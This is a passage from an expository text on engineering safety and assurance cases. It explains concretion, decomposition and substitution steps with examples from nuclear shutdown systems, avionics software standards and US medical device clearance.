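This side-claim looks like the useless one in Tim's case, which merely repeated the doubtful step. A concretion's side-claim will almost always look that way, because it is about what a word covers, so a useful one has to differ in its support. The reactor's side-claim mentions a regulator, so a reviewer can ask for the document in which the regulator accepted the criterion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits side-claims for brevity, but says that a real case would have to state and justify them. Without a side-claim, a concretion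 only rewords the original claim, and a reader may not notice that someone chose the precise meaning.

Tests can't establish the side-claim alone. Even if engineers knew that the pfd was exactly 1 in 2,000, the operator and a resident who lives next to the plant could accept this figure and still disagree about whether the system is safe, and no further testing would settle the matter. A proof that the software meets its specification has the same limitation, because it takes the specification as given. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* explains the general reason by defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, in line with William Lowrance's 1976 work. People can measure a risk, for instance as likelihood times severity, but they have to judge whether it is acceptable, and those affected may judge differently.

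Several kinds of source can help to support the side-claim:

- Law establishes what the operator owes and to whom, though often in words as broad as the top claim.
- A regulator can accept a specific criterion for a specific plant or type of aircraft.
- A standard can set thresholds that vary with what is at stake. DO-178C and the related regulations associate the most demanding software level, A, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and the much less demanding level D with 10⁻³. So what counts as good enough differs by a factor of a million.
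- An agreement among stakeholders can cover matters that regulation ignores, but it carries little weight with people who had no part in it.
- Records of past accidents and hazards can show that the precise claim omits something that has hurt people before.

The hazard records provide facts about the world, while the other sources mostly record decisions. A case usually needs both, because a regulator's approval of a list of demands is poor support if the plant's own records contain an event that isn't on the list.

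### How concretion goes wrong

A concretion can fail because the measurable claim leaves out part of the original meaning. The reactor's pfd is an average over all demands. Suppose one demand in 2,000 is a large pipe break and the system fails every time. Pipe breaks then add only 1 in 2,000 to the pfd, half of what the threshold allows. If the system is reliable enough on ordinary demands, the subclaim is true even though the system never works in what may be the worst accident. Applying the threshold separately to each kind of demand would fix this. So would a rule that doesn't depend on an average, like the one in US aviation that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

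Putting a number on a claim can also lead people to disregard concerns already raised. Bloomfield and Rushby give the Challenger disaster as an example. Engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. When an author replaces a vague claim with a figure, it is worth asking the people who were worried about the claim whether the figure covers their concerns.

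An author may also pick a threshold because the system can meet it. Testing a system to 1 in 100 costs much less than testing it to 1 in 1,000, and an operator short of money could weaken the subclaim to 1 in 100. The tests and everything else below the concretion would still be sound. Only the side-claim, which is the part of the block with the least engineering in it, would be doubtful. Reviewers should therefore ask who proposed the threshold and when. A figure that the regulator set before testing began is much more convincing than one that the developers chose after seeing the results.

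Yet it can be reasonable to fit a claim to the available evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an aircraft type may have only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about hundreds of millions of flights. They propose claiming less at first, perhaps covering six months of operation by a small fleet, and extending the claim as experience accumulates. This openly limits the time span to what the evidence can support, and somebody has to renew the claim after six months. It would be misleading to leave the top claim as "safe" without a date.

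The third failure is a boundary that excludes the harm. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software. Some had been traced to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, but DO-178C doesn't cover those requirements. Someone who hears that the software is correct may reasonably think it won't contribute to a crash. If "correct" means "satisfies its requirements", the claim can be true even when faulty requirements cause a crash. The case's author can widen the boundary, or use a separate part of the case to argue that the requirements are safe. Either way, the side-claim should state which requirements the correctness claim assumes.

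### Entailment or stipulation?

In a deductive concretion, the precise claim must entail the vague one. This may seem odd, because there is no exact probability of failure on demand (pfd) at which a shutdown system stops being safe. A system that fails on 1 demand in 999 is hardly worse than one that fails on 1 in 1,001.

But the precise claim only has to imply the vague one, not mean the same thing. "Tall" has no exact boundary either, yet any adult over two metres is tall. If the threshold is well inside the range everybody would call safe, the step can be deductive without anyone deciding the borderline cases.

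Disagreement is a bigger problem than vagueness. Rushby criticises Toulmin's model of argument because it was meant for contested subjects such as ethics, where people may not share premises. He wants assurance cases to stay close to logic, where anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. But "safe" is partly an ethical term, because it involves how much risk one group may impose on another. The step is still logical, but it will convince only readers who accept the side-claim.

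Alternatively, an author could treat the precise claim as a stipulation: in this document, "safe" means a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000. Something like this is common in GSN, which places definitions in "context" nodes beside the argument. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives the definition of an acceptably secure system as a typical example. Rushby discusses a GSN case whose top claim is that a control system is "acceptably safe to operate". Its context nodes cover the system's definition, its operating role and the tolerability targets. Patrick Graydon found that people interpret such nodes in three ways: as claims that the real system matches the definition, as extra information, or as explanations of terms. He recommends the last, so that readers replace each term with its explanation wherever it occurs. He also warns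 that interpreting the nodes differently can have serious consequences.

Stipulation is simple, and authors can't be mistaken about how they choose to use a word. But the top claim then means no more than the precise claim, while a member of the public will probably read "safe" in the ordinary sense. A stipulation also needs no argument, so nobody has to defend the threshold. The concretion block seems better because it makes the choice of meaning a step with a side-claim, where a reviewer can attach a defeater.

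The two readings also lead to different conclusions when the system misses its target. Suppose tests show that the pfd is about 1 in 800. If the precise claim defines "safe", the system is unsafe. If it is only a sufficient condition, the top claim loses its support but might still be true, perhaps because demands in this plant are very rare.

An author can keep these questions apart by adding an intermediate claim, "the shutdown system is safe as its licence defines the term". If the licence contains the threshold, the step from the pfd to this claim is a matter of definition. A second step goes from this claim to "the shutdown system is safe", supported by a side-claim that the licence's definition is adequate for everyone the plant puts at risk. A resident who thinks the licence is too lenient can challenge that side-claim without disputing the engineering below it.

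## Decomposition: splitting a claim into parts

A precise claim can still be too large for anyone to check all at once. Decomposition splits it into parts that different people can support with different evidence.

Rushby gives two general forms. Suppose a system X has subsystems X1, X2 and so on up to Xn, and write C(X) for the claim that X has property C. In the simpler form, every subsystem must have the same property as the whole:

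> C(X1) and C(X2) and … and C(Xn), therefore C(X)

In the other form, each subsystem has a property of its own to meet:

> C1(X1) and C2(X2) and … and Cn(Xn), therefore C(X)

The reactor's shutdown system would need the second form because its parts do different jobs. Its sensors have to measure the temperature accurately, its logic has to send a shutdown signal when the temperature is too high, and its control rods have to drop when they receive that signal. In both forms every subclaim has to be true, whereas an argument that joins its subclaims by "or" needs only one of them to be true.

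### What an author can split

Adelard lists eight kinds of decomposition. Rushby paraphrases them and adds a ninth, hazard. The examples below are his, except those for function and configuration, which are invented.

| Kind | What the author divides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The system, with the same claim about each part | No software component generates a runtime exception |
| Architecture | The system, with some claims about the overall design | The design stops faults from spreading, and each component works if no outside fault reaches it |
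| Property | The property | Security becomes confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Environment | The system's surroundings | An aircraft system works on the ground, in the air and in transition between them |
| Function | What the system does | A shutdown system detects an unsafe reading, orders a shutdown and inserts the control rods |
| Mode | The ways the system behaves | An aircraft system is safe in take-off, climb, cruise and every other mode |
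| Configuration | The versions in which the system exists | A drone is safe with the small battery and with the large one |
| Phase | Time | A reactor is safe in operation, and the plan for disposing of it is safe |
| Hazard | The things that could cause harm | A control system deals adequately with each of its three hazards |

Rushby calls the absence of hazards from Adelard's list "surprising", since engineers often organise safety arguments around them. He suggests that Adelard may have counted them under environment, because its guidance mentions dividing an argument by the kinds of threat that the environment poses. The categories overlap. Rushby lists air, ground and transition as an example of environment, but elsewhere in the same report he calls them modes. The choice of label matters little as long as the block has the right side-claim.

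It matters more that the parts are parts of the same thing. Rushby criticises the GSN standard's example case for an "acceptably safe" control system because one of its two main subclaims is about hazards, the other is about a method, and nothing connects them. The first is that the developers have dealt with all the hazards. The second is that they built the software to a suitable integrity level, which is a grade of rigour in development. The software might cause hazards, or it might control them. In his revised version, Rushby divides the top claim by hazard alone and moves the claims about the software lower down, where they support the failure rates for particular hazards.

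### What the side-claim has to cover

For a decomposition to be deductive, the side-claim has to establish three things:

- the list of parts is complete;
- the property distributes over the parts and the way they fit together;
- the subclaims cover the effects that the parts have on one another.

A property distributes over the parts if the whole must have it whenever all the parts do. "Contains no lead" distributes over the parts of a circuit board, as long as the solder contains no lead either. "Weighs less than a kilogram" doesn't distribute, because ten parts that each weigh half a kilogram make a whole that weighs five kilograms.

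Strictly, if a property distributes over the parts and the way they fit together, that already accounts for interactions. Interactions still deserve a separate check because they are easy to miss when each team looks at its own part.

In a property decomposition, distribution is usually a matter of definition, so most of the doubt is about completeness. If "secure" means only confidential, intact and available, the three subclaims establish the claim without further argument. But a bank may also need proof of who sent a payment order, which none of the three clearly covers. The list is then incomplete for the bank, even if it suits other organisations.

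An author can deal with an interaction by treating it as a part. Rushby reproduces a diagram from HARMONICS, a research project on nuclear control software, which contains the claim that the testing tools for a shutdown system work as expected. This claim has three subclaims:

- the test harness, which runs the tests, does so correctly and outputs the results;
- any failure of the oracle reveals itself;
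- the harness interacts correctly with the oracle.

The side-claim is that the testing tools consist of "test harness, oracle and their interaction". A reviewer who suspects a fourth element, such as the database that stores the results, can attach a defeater to the side-claim.

GSN makes such omissions easier, because authors often connect a goal directly to its subgoals without explaining the step. Rushby thinks this is because the link in GSN is generally assumed to be some kind of decomposition. He warns that different readers may then explain the step differently.

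Bloomfield and Rushby also include disjointness in the side-claim when subclaims divide up the possible concerns about the parent. Disjointness isn't logically necessary, since the parent claim still follows if two subclaims both cover landing in fog. But whether subclaims are diverse, partitioned or overlapping affects how to calculate confidence in the parent claim.

### A split that works and one that fails

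A runtime exception is an error that interrupts a program while it is running, such as an attempt to divide by zero. Rushby suggests that an author might show that a software system will generate no runtime exceptions by showing that none of its components will. This works if the components contain all the system's code, because an exception has to arise in some piece of code.

Even here, the subclaims need careful wording. Suppose one component divides by a number that it receives from another. Testing it alone with nonzero numbers doesn't show what happens when the other component sends a zero, so the subclaim has to cover every value that the rest of the system can send. Shared resources cause a different problem. Five components may each run without trouble alone but together use up the memory and cause an exception.

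Rushby contrasts this with an aeroplane. Showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe. Even if every part is faultless, the wings may be in the wrong place for the aircraft's centre of gravity, so that the pilot can't control it.

The word "safe" also changes meaning when a claim about the whole is split into claims about its parts. A safe wheel won't burst or come off, but a safe aircraft must do much more than that. An author can test a proposed split by asking where a violation of the claim would occur. A claim that no exceptions occur can be split by component because each exception occurs in one component, whereas loss of control happens to the whole aircraft.

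### Dividing a time limit

The second general form can handle some properties that don't distribute. Rushby's example is a system that has to meet a limit of 10 milliseconds (ms). It has three subsystems, with limits of 3 ms, 4 ms and 2 ms:

3 + 4 + 2 = 9 ms

That leaves 1 ms for whatever connects the subsystems, such as passing data from one to the next. Rushby says only that the step needs some assumptions about the timing of this mechanism. Written out, the side-claim might be:

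> For each response, the three subsystems run once, one after another, and handovers and waiting take at most 1 ms in total.

Each part of this sentence matters. If the second subsystem has to run twice, the total can reach 13 ms, not counting handovers, even though all three subclaims are still true. If other software can interrupt the subsystems for 2 ms, the total can reach 11 ms. If the subsystems instead ran at the same time on separate processors, the work would take only as long as the slowest one, 4 ms.

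The first general form would not work here, because three subsystems that each met the parent's limit of 10 ms could take 30 ms in total.

### Hazards in combination

Interactions are hardest to cover when a claim is decomposed by hazard, because hazards can occur together. The control system from the GSN standard has three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. The subclaims are that the design has eliminated H1, that the probability of H2 is below 10⁻⁶ per year, and that the probability of H3 is below 10⁻³ per year. Further premises state that these are the only hazards and give the worst severity of H2 and H3.

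Rushby labels this step deductive but points out that it isn't, because it assumes the hazards are independent and ignores combinations of them. He thinks the label is still useful because it gives reviewers a greater obligation to find such gaps.

If H2 and H3 are independent, the probability that both occur in the same year is below 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. But if a power failure can trigger both, the probability could be close to 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher. The premises also don't cover how severe the two would be together. Two hazards that are minor on their own, such as a small gas leak and a faulty switch that sparks, can be lethal in combination.

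In a full argument, every possible combination would need a subclaim. Each hazard is either present or absent, so n hazards give 2ⁿ combinations. In one of these no hazard is present, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 to consider:

| Hazards | Combinations to consider |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Bloomfield and Rushby work through the first row. Two hazards need three subcases, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. They add that a hazard might occur a second time while the system is still dealing with the first. The formula doesn't count repeats or the order in which hazards occur, so the actual number of cases can be larger.

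Nobody writes 1,023 subcases. Engineers can reduce the number in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption:

- They can remove a hazard from the design. Eliminating H1 reduces the seven combinations to three. The assumption is that the hazard really has gone. In the GSN example the evidence for this is formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, so the proof has to match the real system.
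- They can stop at pairs. Ten hazards give 10 single cases and 45 pairs, so 55 subcases replace 1,023. The assumption is that three or more hazards will almost never occur together, which may be false if a fire or a flood can cause many at once.
- They can put all the remaining combinations into one subcase called "everything else", as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. The list is then complete by definition, but somebody has to find an argument that holds for a very mixed group.
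- They can show that a single response deals with every combination. Shutting down a reactor is the right response to high temperature, to high pressure and to both. The assumption is that no combination disables the response, as an earthquake might if it jammed the control rods.

The side-claim should describe the method the team used. A team that stopped at pairs can't support a claim that it considered all hazards "singly and in combination". It can say that it considered them singly and in pairs, and explain why it thinks three occurring together are rare enough to accept. A reviewer can then look for a shared cause that the team overlooked.

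### Emergent properties and architecture

Safety is usually an emergent property, which means that it arises from the way a system's parts interact. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of an autonomous car, engineers can measure the percentage of objects that the vision system identifies correctly, but this is far from enough to show that the car is safe.

For example, suppose a car's vision system reports a pedestrian within 0.5 seconds, as its specification requires, but the braking software allows only 0.1 seconds for the report to arrive. Both pass their own tests. At 72 km/h the car travels 20 metres per second, so the extra 0.4 seconds makes it start braking 8 metres later than planned. Testing either component more thoroughly against its own specification wouldn't reveal the problem.

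One way to make the argument sound is to include claims about the architecture, the overall design that connects the components. Rushby's example is a partitioning architecture, which limits how faults spread between components. If the author can show that it does this, the author can assume fairly harmless surroundings in the subclaims about each component. Engineers examining a display, for example, no longer have to ask what happens when the navigation software goes wrong.

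The partitioning then becomes critical and needs its own argument. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into time partitioning and space partitioning. In an operating system, time partitioning prevents one task from taking another's processor time, and space partitioning prevents it from overwriting another's memory. These are separate claims, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, might enforce both, so a single kernel bug could defeat both.

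Architecture can also help with components whose behaviour nobody can explain. When developers write a case for an existing component, they have to discover why it has the properties they claim. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be impossible for systems that use machine learning, because such systems lack the structure and design that could explain those properties. Developers can instead place the component in an architecture where it needs little or no trust. For instance, a simple monitor could check each command from a learned controller and override the dangerous ones. The case would then depend mainly on claims about the monitor, including that it can recognise a dangerous command and act in time.

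### Contracts between components

Engineers can also write down what each component needs from the others. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, take this approach from computer science. They work at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. In their method, each component has one or more contracts, which have two parts:

> contract = (assumptions, guarantee)

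The assumptions describe the component's environment, which includes the other components. The guarantee is a property the component provides as long as the assumptions hold.

In the car, the vision system guarantees a report within 0.5 seconds, and the planning software assumes one within 0.1 seconds. Each component can satisfy its own contract, but the two don't fit together because the guarantee is weaker than the assumption that depends on it. The guarantee has to be at least as strong as the assumption, a relation McGeorge and Glomsrud call refinement. A guarantee of 0.08 seconds would refine the planning software's assumption.

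The argument for the whole system therefore needs claims that each component, and the system as a whole, satisfies its contracts, and claims that every assumption about another component follows from a guarantee or from an assumption about the outside world. McGeorge and Glomsrud's example assurance case has eight modules, one each for the system, its three components and the four refinements. Specialists can write the modules for their own components without learning the theory of contracts.

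This arrangement makes changes easier. Engineers who replace a component have to justify the new component's contract and the refinements that involve it, but they don't have to reopen the argument about the system, because it refers only to an assumption, not the component that satisfies it. *Assurance Cases for Block-configurable Software*, by Hawkins, Miyazawa and colleagues, has a similar aim for software that developers adapt to new functions by rearranging existing components and adjusting their settings. It bases a modular case on formal analysis of each component's preconditions, so that developers can reuse as much of the assurance as possible after a change.

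One weakness of contracts that a reviewer should check for is circular reasoning. Suppose component A guarantees correct output if B's output is correct, and B guarantees correct output if A's is. Both can produce incorrect output and still satisfy their contracts, because neither assumption holds. Rushby discusses the same danger for subclaims that rely on one another. His solution is to order them so that each relies only on the ones before it.

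The other weakness is that contracts allow systematic checks only of the interactions somebody thought to include. Two electronic units may exchange data exactly as their contracts require while heat from one slowly damages the other. McGeorge and Glomsrud rely on separate work to ensure that the contracts are complete, including their coverage of component interaction and emergent behaviour.

### Supporting a claim of completeness

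Some lists of subclaims are complete as a matter of logic. To show that a property always holds, an author can show that it holds when the system starts and that it remains true thereafter, since these two subclaims cover every moment.

Other lists come from how people built the system. For example, developers can take a list of software components from the program's build records. The list might contain a mistake, but a second person can check it against the program.

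Hazards are different because no master list of them exists, and a claim's wording can obscure this. One of Adelard's sample claims is "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log", which would be true even if a team had identified only one of fifty hazards, as long as it managed that one adequately. The example in the GSN standard also refers to "identified" hazards, and includes a separate assumption that all hazards have been identified. The argument that the system is safe because its hazards are managed depends on that assumption.

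The usual support for a claim that all hazards have been identified is a recognised hazard analysis by competent people. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people judge such an analysis by the method's historical record, the reasons for using it and the diligence of the work, not by the number of hazards found. This seems right, since a team that has found 200 hazards may still have missed others.

Such evidence shows how people searched, but the side-claim is about which hazards exist, so the evidence can't rule out a missed one. It is weakest for the most novel systems, because a method's record comes from earlier systems. Rushby makes a similar point about standards, which collect past experience and may not anticipate the hazards of something new. A second team with a different background could help, because people with the same training may overlook the same things.

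A list can also become incomplete after the analysis. Rushby describes how software developers sometimes find a condition for which the system requirements define no behaviour, or find that they can't achieve the specified behaviour in some circumstances. They must report this to the systems engineers, who decide whether to add or change a requirement. He concludes that a full software case needs evidence of a reliable process for noticing and reporting such problems. Without that process, a hazard analysis supports claims only about the system as the team understood it at the time, which may differ from the system that goes into service.

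## Substitution: replacing a claim with one about something equivalent

Engineers can rarely examine the actual system under all the conditions it will meet in service. Instead they test a copy in a laboratory, analyse a model, or read source code that a compiler will turn into the running program. A substitution block carries their result over to the system the claim is about.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the general form: property A of a model P ensures property B of another model Q. By "model" they mean any description of the system from some point of view, so a requirements document counts as one. In the notation used for decomposition:

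> A(P), therefore B(Q)

A substitution's side-claim is about how two things are related, for example whether a laboratory copy behaves like the original. A regulator cannot settle that by decision, as it partly can for a concretion, where the side-claim is about what a word covers.

Many substitutions change either the object or the property and leave the other alone:

| What changes | Subclaim | Parent claim | Side-claim |
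|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The code implements the low-level requirements | The code implements the high-level requirements | Any code that implements the low-level requirements also implements the high-level ones |
| Object | The model of the grid keeps consumers supplied | The real grid keeps consumers supplied | The real grid does at least as well as the model |
| Object | The old version meets its time limit | The new version meets its time limit | Nothing in the new version makes it slower |
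| Property | The tests ran every line of the code | The code has no unreachable lines | The tool recorded correctly which lines ran |

Low-level requirements are the detailed ones from which programmers write code.

### When the object changes

If the property stays the same, the side-claim is usually that P and Q are equivalent in the respects that matter to that property. The step doesn't strictly need equivalence, because the result only has to carry over in one direction, and that direction depends on the property.

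Suppose engineers don't know exactly how long a shutdown signal takes to arrive, so their model allows any delay from 0 to 100 ms. In the real system, the delay is always between 20 and 40 ms. A proof that the signal in the model never takes more than 100 ms also holds for the real system, because the model allows every real delay. But the model also allows the signal to arrive within 10 ms, which is impossible in the real system. A claim that something never happens therefore carries over only if the model includes everything the real system can do, and a claim that something can happen carries over only if everything the model can do is possible in reality.

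Moving from an old version to a new one is riskier for software than for most physical products. The US National Academies note that limited testing gives compelling evidence about physical artefacts, but that many of the assumptions behind quality control on production lines don't hold for software. A steel beam 1% thicker than the tested one will be about as strong, but changing a single character in a program may make it behave completely differently. "The change was small" is therefore a poor side-claim for software. A better one identifies the parts of the program that the change can affect and states that the property doesn't depend on them or that engineers have retested them.

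### Traceability and proof

Engineers commonly use traceability analysis to compare two levels of requirements. They link low-level requirements to the high-level requirements they help to meet, then look for any left unlinked. An unlinked high-level requirement suggests an omission, and an unlinked low-level requirement may be an unwanted extra.

For example, suppose a high-level requirement is that the software sends the shutdown signal within 100 ms of the temperature passing its limit. The low-level requirements are:

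- L1: read the temperature every 20 ms;
- L2: decide that the temperature is too high after one reading above the limit;
- L3: send the signal within 30 ms of that decision;
- L4: write every reading to a log.

L1, L2 and L3 all link to the high-level requirement. In the worst case, the temperature passes its limit just after a reading, so the software needs 20 ms to detect this and 30 ms to send the signal, 50 ms in total. L4 links to nothing, so somebody has to justify it or remove it.

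Suppose a developer changes L2 to require five high readings in a row, to prevent false alarms. The worst case becomes 5 × 20 + 30 = 130 ms, which breaks the high-level requirement, yet every trace link is still in place. The links only record that somebody thought one requirement was relevant to another, so a reviewer still has to work through the content of the lower-level requirements to check that together they are enough.

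That review can only be reliable if the requirements are clear. DO-178C has an objective that high-level requirements be verifiable, which Rushby suggests reading as a "confidence claim". Meeting this objective gives more reason to trust the people who compared the requirements with the level above, but it doesn't show that the two agree.

Formal proof is stricter. Engineers write both descriptions in a mathematical language and prove that the lower one permits only behaviour that the upper one allows. In the example, the proof would fail as soon as L2 changed. Engineers can also apply formal proof to the tools that translate one description into another. HARMONICS's *Project Periodic Report* lists "equivalence properties" among the things formal verification can address. These are checks that a compiler or similar tool has not introduced discrepancies with the source code.

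A proof of correspondence still relates one text to another. If the high-level requirements were originally in English, somebody had to translate them into mathematics, and the proof won't reveal a mistake in that translation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the evidence for a side-claim may concern the model rather than the actual system, for instance whether the model is well formed. Such evidence is necessary, but the case also needs a step that connects the model to the system.

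### When the property changes

In the other special case, the object stays the same and a result about one property supports a claim about another. In the last row of the table, for example, a test ran a line of code, so that line is reachable. If the record of which lines ran is accurate, this step is deductive and needs little explanation.

Most steps from one property to another need an explanation, which may be long and mathematical. Bloomfield and Rushby would put this explanation in a theory, whose conditions then appear in the argument as side-claims, each with its own support. Their example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. A theory of MC/DC would explain how to measure it, what problems can arise, and how coverage of the executable code can justify a claim that the code contains no unintended functions.

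Roughly, MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should order a shutdown if the temperature or the pressure is high. Three tests are enough: neither is high, only the temperature is high, and only the pressure is high. Now suppose a programmer has secretly added a third condition, so the program also orders a shutdown when somebody types 999. The requirements don't mention 999, so no test based on them will include that input. The coverage tool will report that the third condition never affected the outcome, and an engineer will ask why it is there.

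This reasoning depends on the side-claim that the testers derived the tests from the requirements, not from the code. If they had read the code, noticed the third condition and written a test that types 999, coverage would be complete and the unintended function would still be in the program. A second side-claim is that the tool measured the code that will run, since a compiler may add instructions that don't appear in the source.

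The theory has limits even when both side-claims hold, and it should include them. For example, a program might look up a number in a table with one wrong entry. The same lines run whichever entry the program reads, so the tests can achieve full coverage without ever using the wrong one. MC/DC is good at exposing unintended conditions but often misses unintended values. An author who claims "no unintended functions" based on MC/DC should say whether that means conditions or values.

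Using a theory saves repeated work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that once reviewers generally accept a theory, it can act as a "pre-certified" part of the case, and reviewers need only check that it suits the system and that the author has applied it properly. A substitution of this kind often turns a measured claim, such as a coverage figure, into a useful one.

### The Stepwise Shutdown System

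The HARMONICS project ran from 2011 to 2015 with five partners, including Adelard. Its guidance on safety justification described all five blocks. To demonstrate its methods publicly, the project developed a case study of a system that shuts down a reactor in steps. *Design, Implementation and V&V of a Stepwise Shutdown System* (2013) describes it as an illustrative example. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the team generalised it from a real, confidential case.

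The study makes substitutions at several levels. It first identifies the shutdown system as an isolated part of a larger control system, which engineers can analyse separately. It then replaces a claim about the shutdown system within the larger system with one about the shutdown system alone, and the side-claim is that the shutdown system is isolated enough. Next, it replaces the claim that the system implements its functional and timing requirements with the same claim about its design, then its software, and then its source code. A related case study in the same project, on a typical reactor protection system, continued to the claim that the executable code is equivalent to the C source code. CORDIS reports that not all the tools needed for that verification existed yet.

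For the software's pfd, the team turned to statistical testing, in which engineers run many simulated demands and count the failures. A real plant would take far too long to produce enough demands. The tested copy therefore stands in for the installed system, and the simulated demands stand in for real ones. The public study sets out the justification for this as a list of "sources of doubt". A companion study of another piece of software, labelled X1, organises its justification under two headings, a realistic model of system use and an adequate test environment. As side-claims, they might read:

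> The simulated demands occur in the same proportions, and with the same range of conditions, as demands in the plant.

> The software behaves in the test environment as it would in the plant.

The first matters because the pfd depends on the mixture of demands. Suppose the software fails on 1 in 10,000 slow temperature rises and on 1 in 100 sudden pressure drops. If 5% of the simulated demands are pressure drops, the pfd is:

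0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,700

If 20% of the demands in the real plant are pressure drops, it is:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.00208, or about 1 in 480

The software is the same in both calculations, but it meets a target of 1 in 1,000 in the laboratory and misses it in the plant. Running more tests with the wrong mixture would only make the engineers more confident in a figure that does not apply to the plant.

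In a study published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, researchers took a more systematic approach to the mixture when they tested the control system of an experimental loop in a research reactor. They used the reactor's existing risk assessment to work out when the system would have to act, and a separate model of heat and water flow to simulate the pressures and temperatures at those moments. This is much better than guessing, but it adds two substitutions, because the tests can include only accidents that the risk assessment covers, and the simulated pressures are only as accurate as the flow model.

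The claim about the test environment can be false even if the tested software is an exact copy. Suppose the software counts milliseconds in a 32-bit timer, which wraps around to zero after about 50 days. If the engineers restart the software before every test, they will never test a demand that arrives just after the timer has wrapped around, while the installed system may run for a year without a restart. Restarting helps with the statistics because it makes each test independent of the last, but it also removes one of the conditions that the tests should represent. CORDIS mentions a similar trade-off in current practice between the realism of the tests and their scale.

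The case study shows how to lay out such arguments but offers little evidence that they are right. The system is simplified, and nobody could compare its predicted pfd with years of operation. CORDIS describes some aspects of the work as immature and says the combined approach needs more validation.

### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

Medical device regulation in the United States has a longer record of substitution. Most devices that need a review before sale go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions about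 safety or effectiveness.

In CAE terms, the parent claim is "the new device is safe", the subclaim is "the predicate is safe", and the side-claim is that the new device is at least as safe as the predicate. The 510(k) submission concentrates on the side-claim. The subclaim can have much weaker support, because devices already on sale when the law took effect in 1976 could serve as predicates without any FDA review of their safety. If the predicate is unsafe, showing that the new device is equivalent to it does not show that the new device is safe.

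The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that the route could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It added that it was not suggesting that the devices on the market were unsafe.

Recalls give a rough idea of how well clearance has predicted safety. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 devices recalled between 2005 and 2009 because they could cause serious harm or death. Of these, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval, a stricter route that requires the manufacturer to provide evidence about the device itself. Far more devices go through 510(k), so they would make up most recalls even if each one were no more likely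 to be faulty than one with premarket approval.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) avoided part of this problem by comparing 510(k) devices with one another. Of 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021, 127 had identifiable predicates, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The recalled devices were about 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have such a predicate. The comparison can't show that the new devices inherited particular faults, and recalls only capture problems that somebody noticed. Still, we would expect this result if the new devices were often truly equivalent to their predicates, since a device that closely resembles a faulty one tends to share its faults. In that case, the weak part of the argument is the subclaim about the predicate.

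### Long chains and later changes

A cleared device can become the predicate for the next one, so small differences can accumulate. Suppose each comparison of an implant with the previous generation could miss an increase of up to 5% in the failure rate. After ten generations, the failure rate could be 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original, even though every comparison was satisfactory.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of an artificial hip, the DePuy ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, when British registry data showed that about one in eight patients had needed the hip replaced within five years. The ancestry shows that the comparisons were a poor substitute for following patients who had this hip, though it doesn't prove that accumulated differences between the devices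 caused the failures.

The chains in a software case are shorter, but the same problem occurs with time limits and numerical accuracy. If a model is accurate to within 2% of a simulation, and the simulation is accurate to within 3% of the plant, the author can't claim that the model is within 3% of the plant, because the errors may add up to about 5%. An author can control this by setting an error budget for the whole chain, as in the decomposition of a time limit, or by comparing the last item directly with the first.

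A comparison can also go out of date. The plant may change its fuel, which alters the mixture of demands, or the developers may install a new version of the compiler. Neither change affects the wording of the substitution, and the old test report remains accurate about the old conditions. A medical device used as a predicate may later be recalled, but a manufacturer's voluntary recall doesn't by itself prevent others from using the device as a predicate. The side-claim should therefore give the versions and conditions that the engineers compared, so that readers can see when a later change invalidates it.

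### Equivalent for which purpose?

Authors often write that two things are "equivalent for this purpose". Any two distinct things differ in some respect, so a reviewer needs to know the purpose to tell which differences matter.

Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory once it has finished with it. An optimising compiler may delete this step because nothing later in the program reads that part of the memory. The compiled program still produces the same outputs as the source code, so the two are equivalent for a claim about correct results, but not for a claim about secrecy, since an attacker could find the password in memory. If the side-claim is only "the executable is equivalent to the source", an author could use the same comparison to support both claims.

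The risk is greatest when people reuse an argument. *Harmonized Component Level Safety Demonstration* (2018), from the Swedish energy research organisation Energiforsk, examined whether nuclear operators could share the safety justification for a component, and whether Finland could use assessments made in the UK. It found that harmonised justification was feasible, but that there were technical and commercial obstacles to using the UK assessments. An assessment that a sensor is suitable for one plant may depend on that plant's temperatures, maintenance intervals and range of demands. An identical sensor in a second plant may face conditions that the assessment doesn't cover. The same care is needed when a benchmark result stands in for an AI system's performance in real use.

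A side-claim that names its purpose might read:

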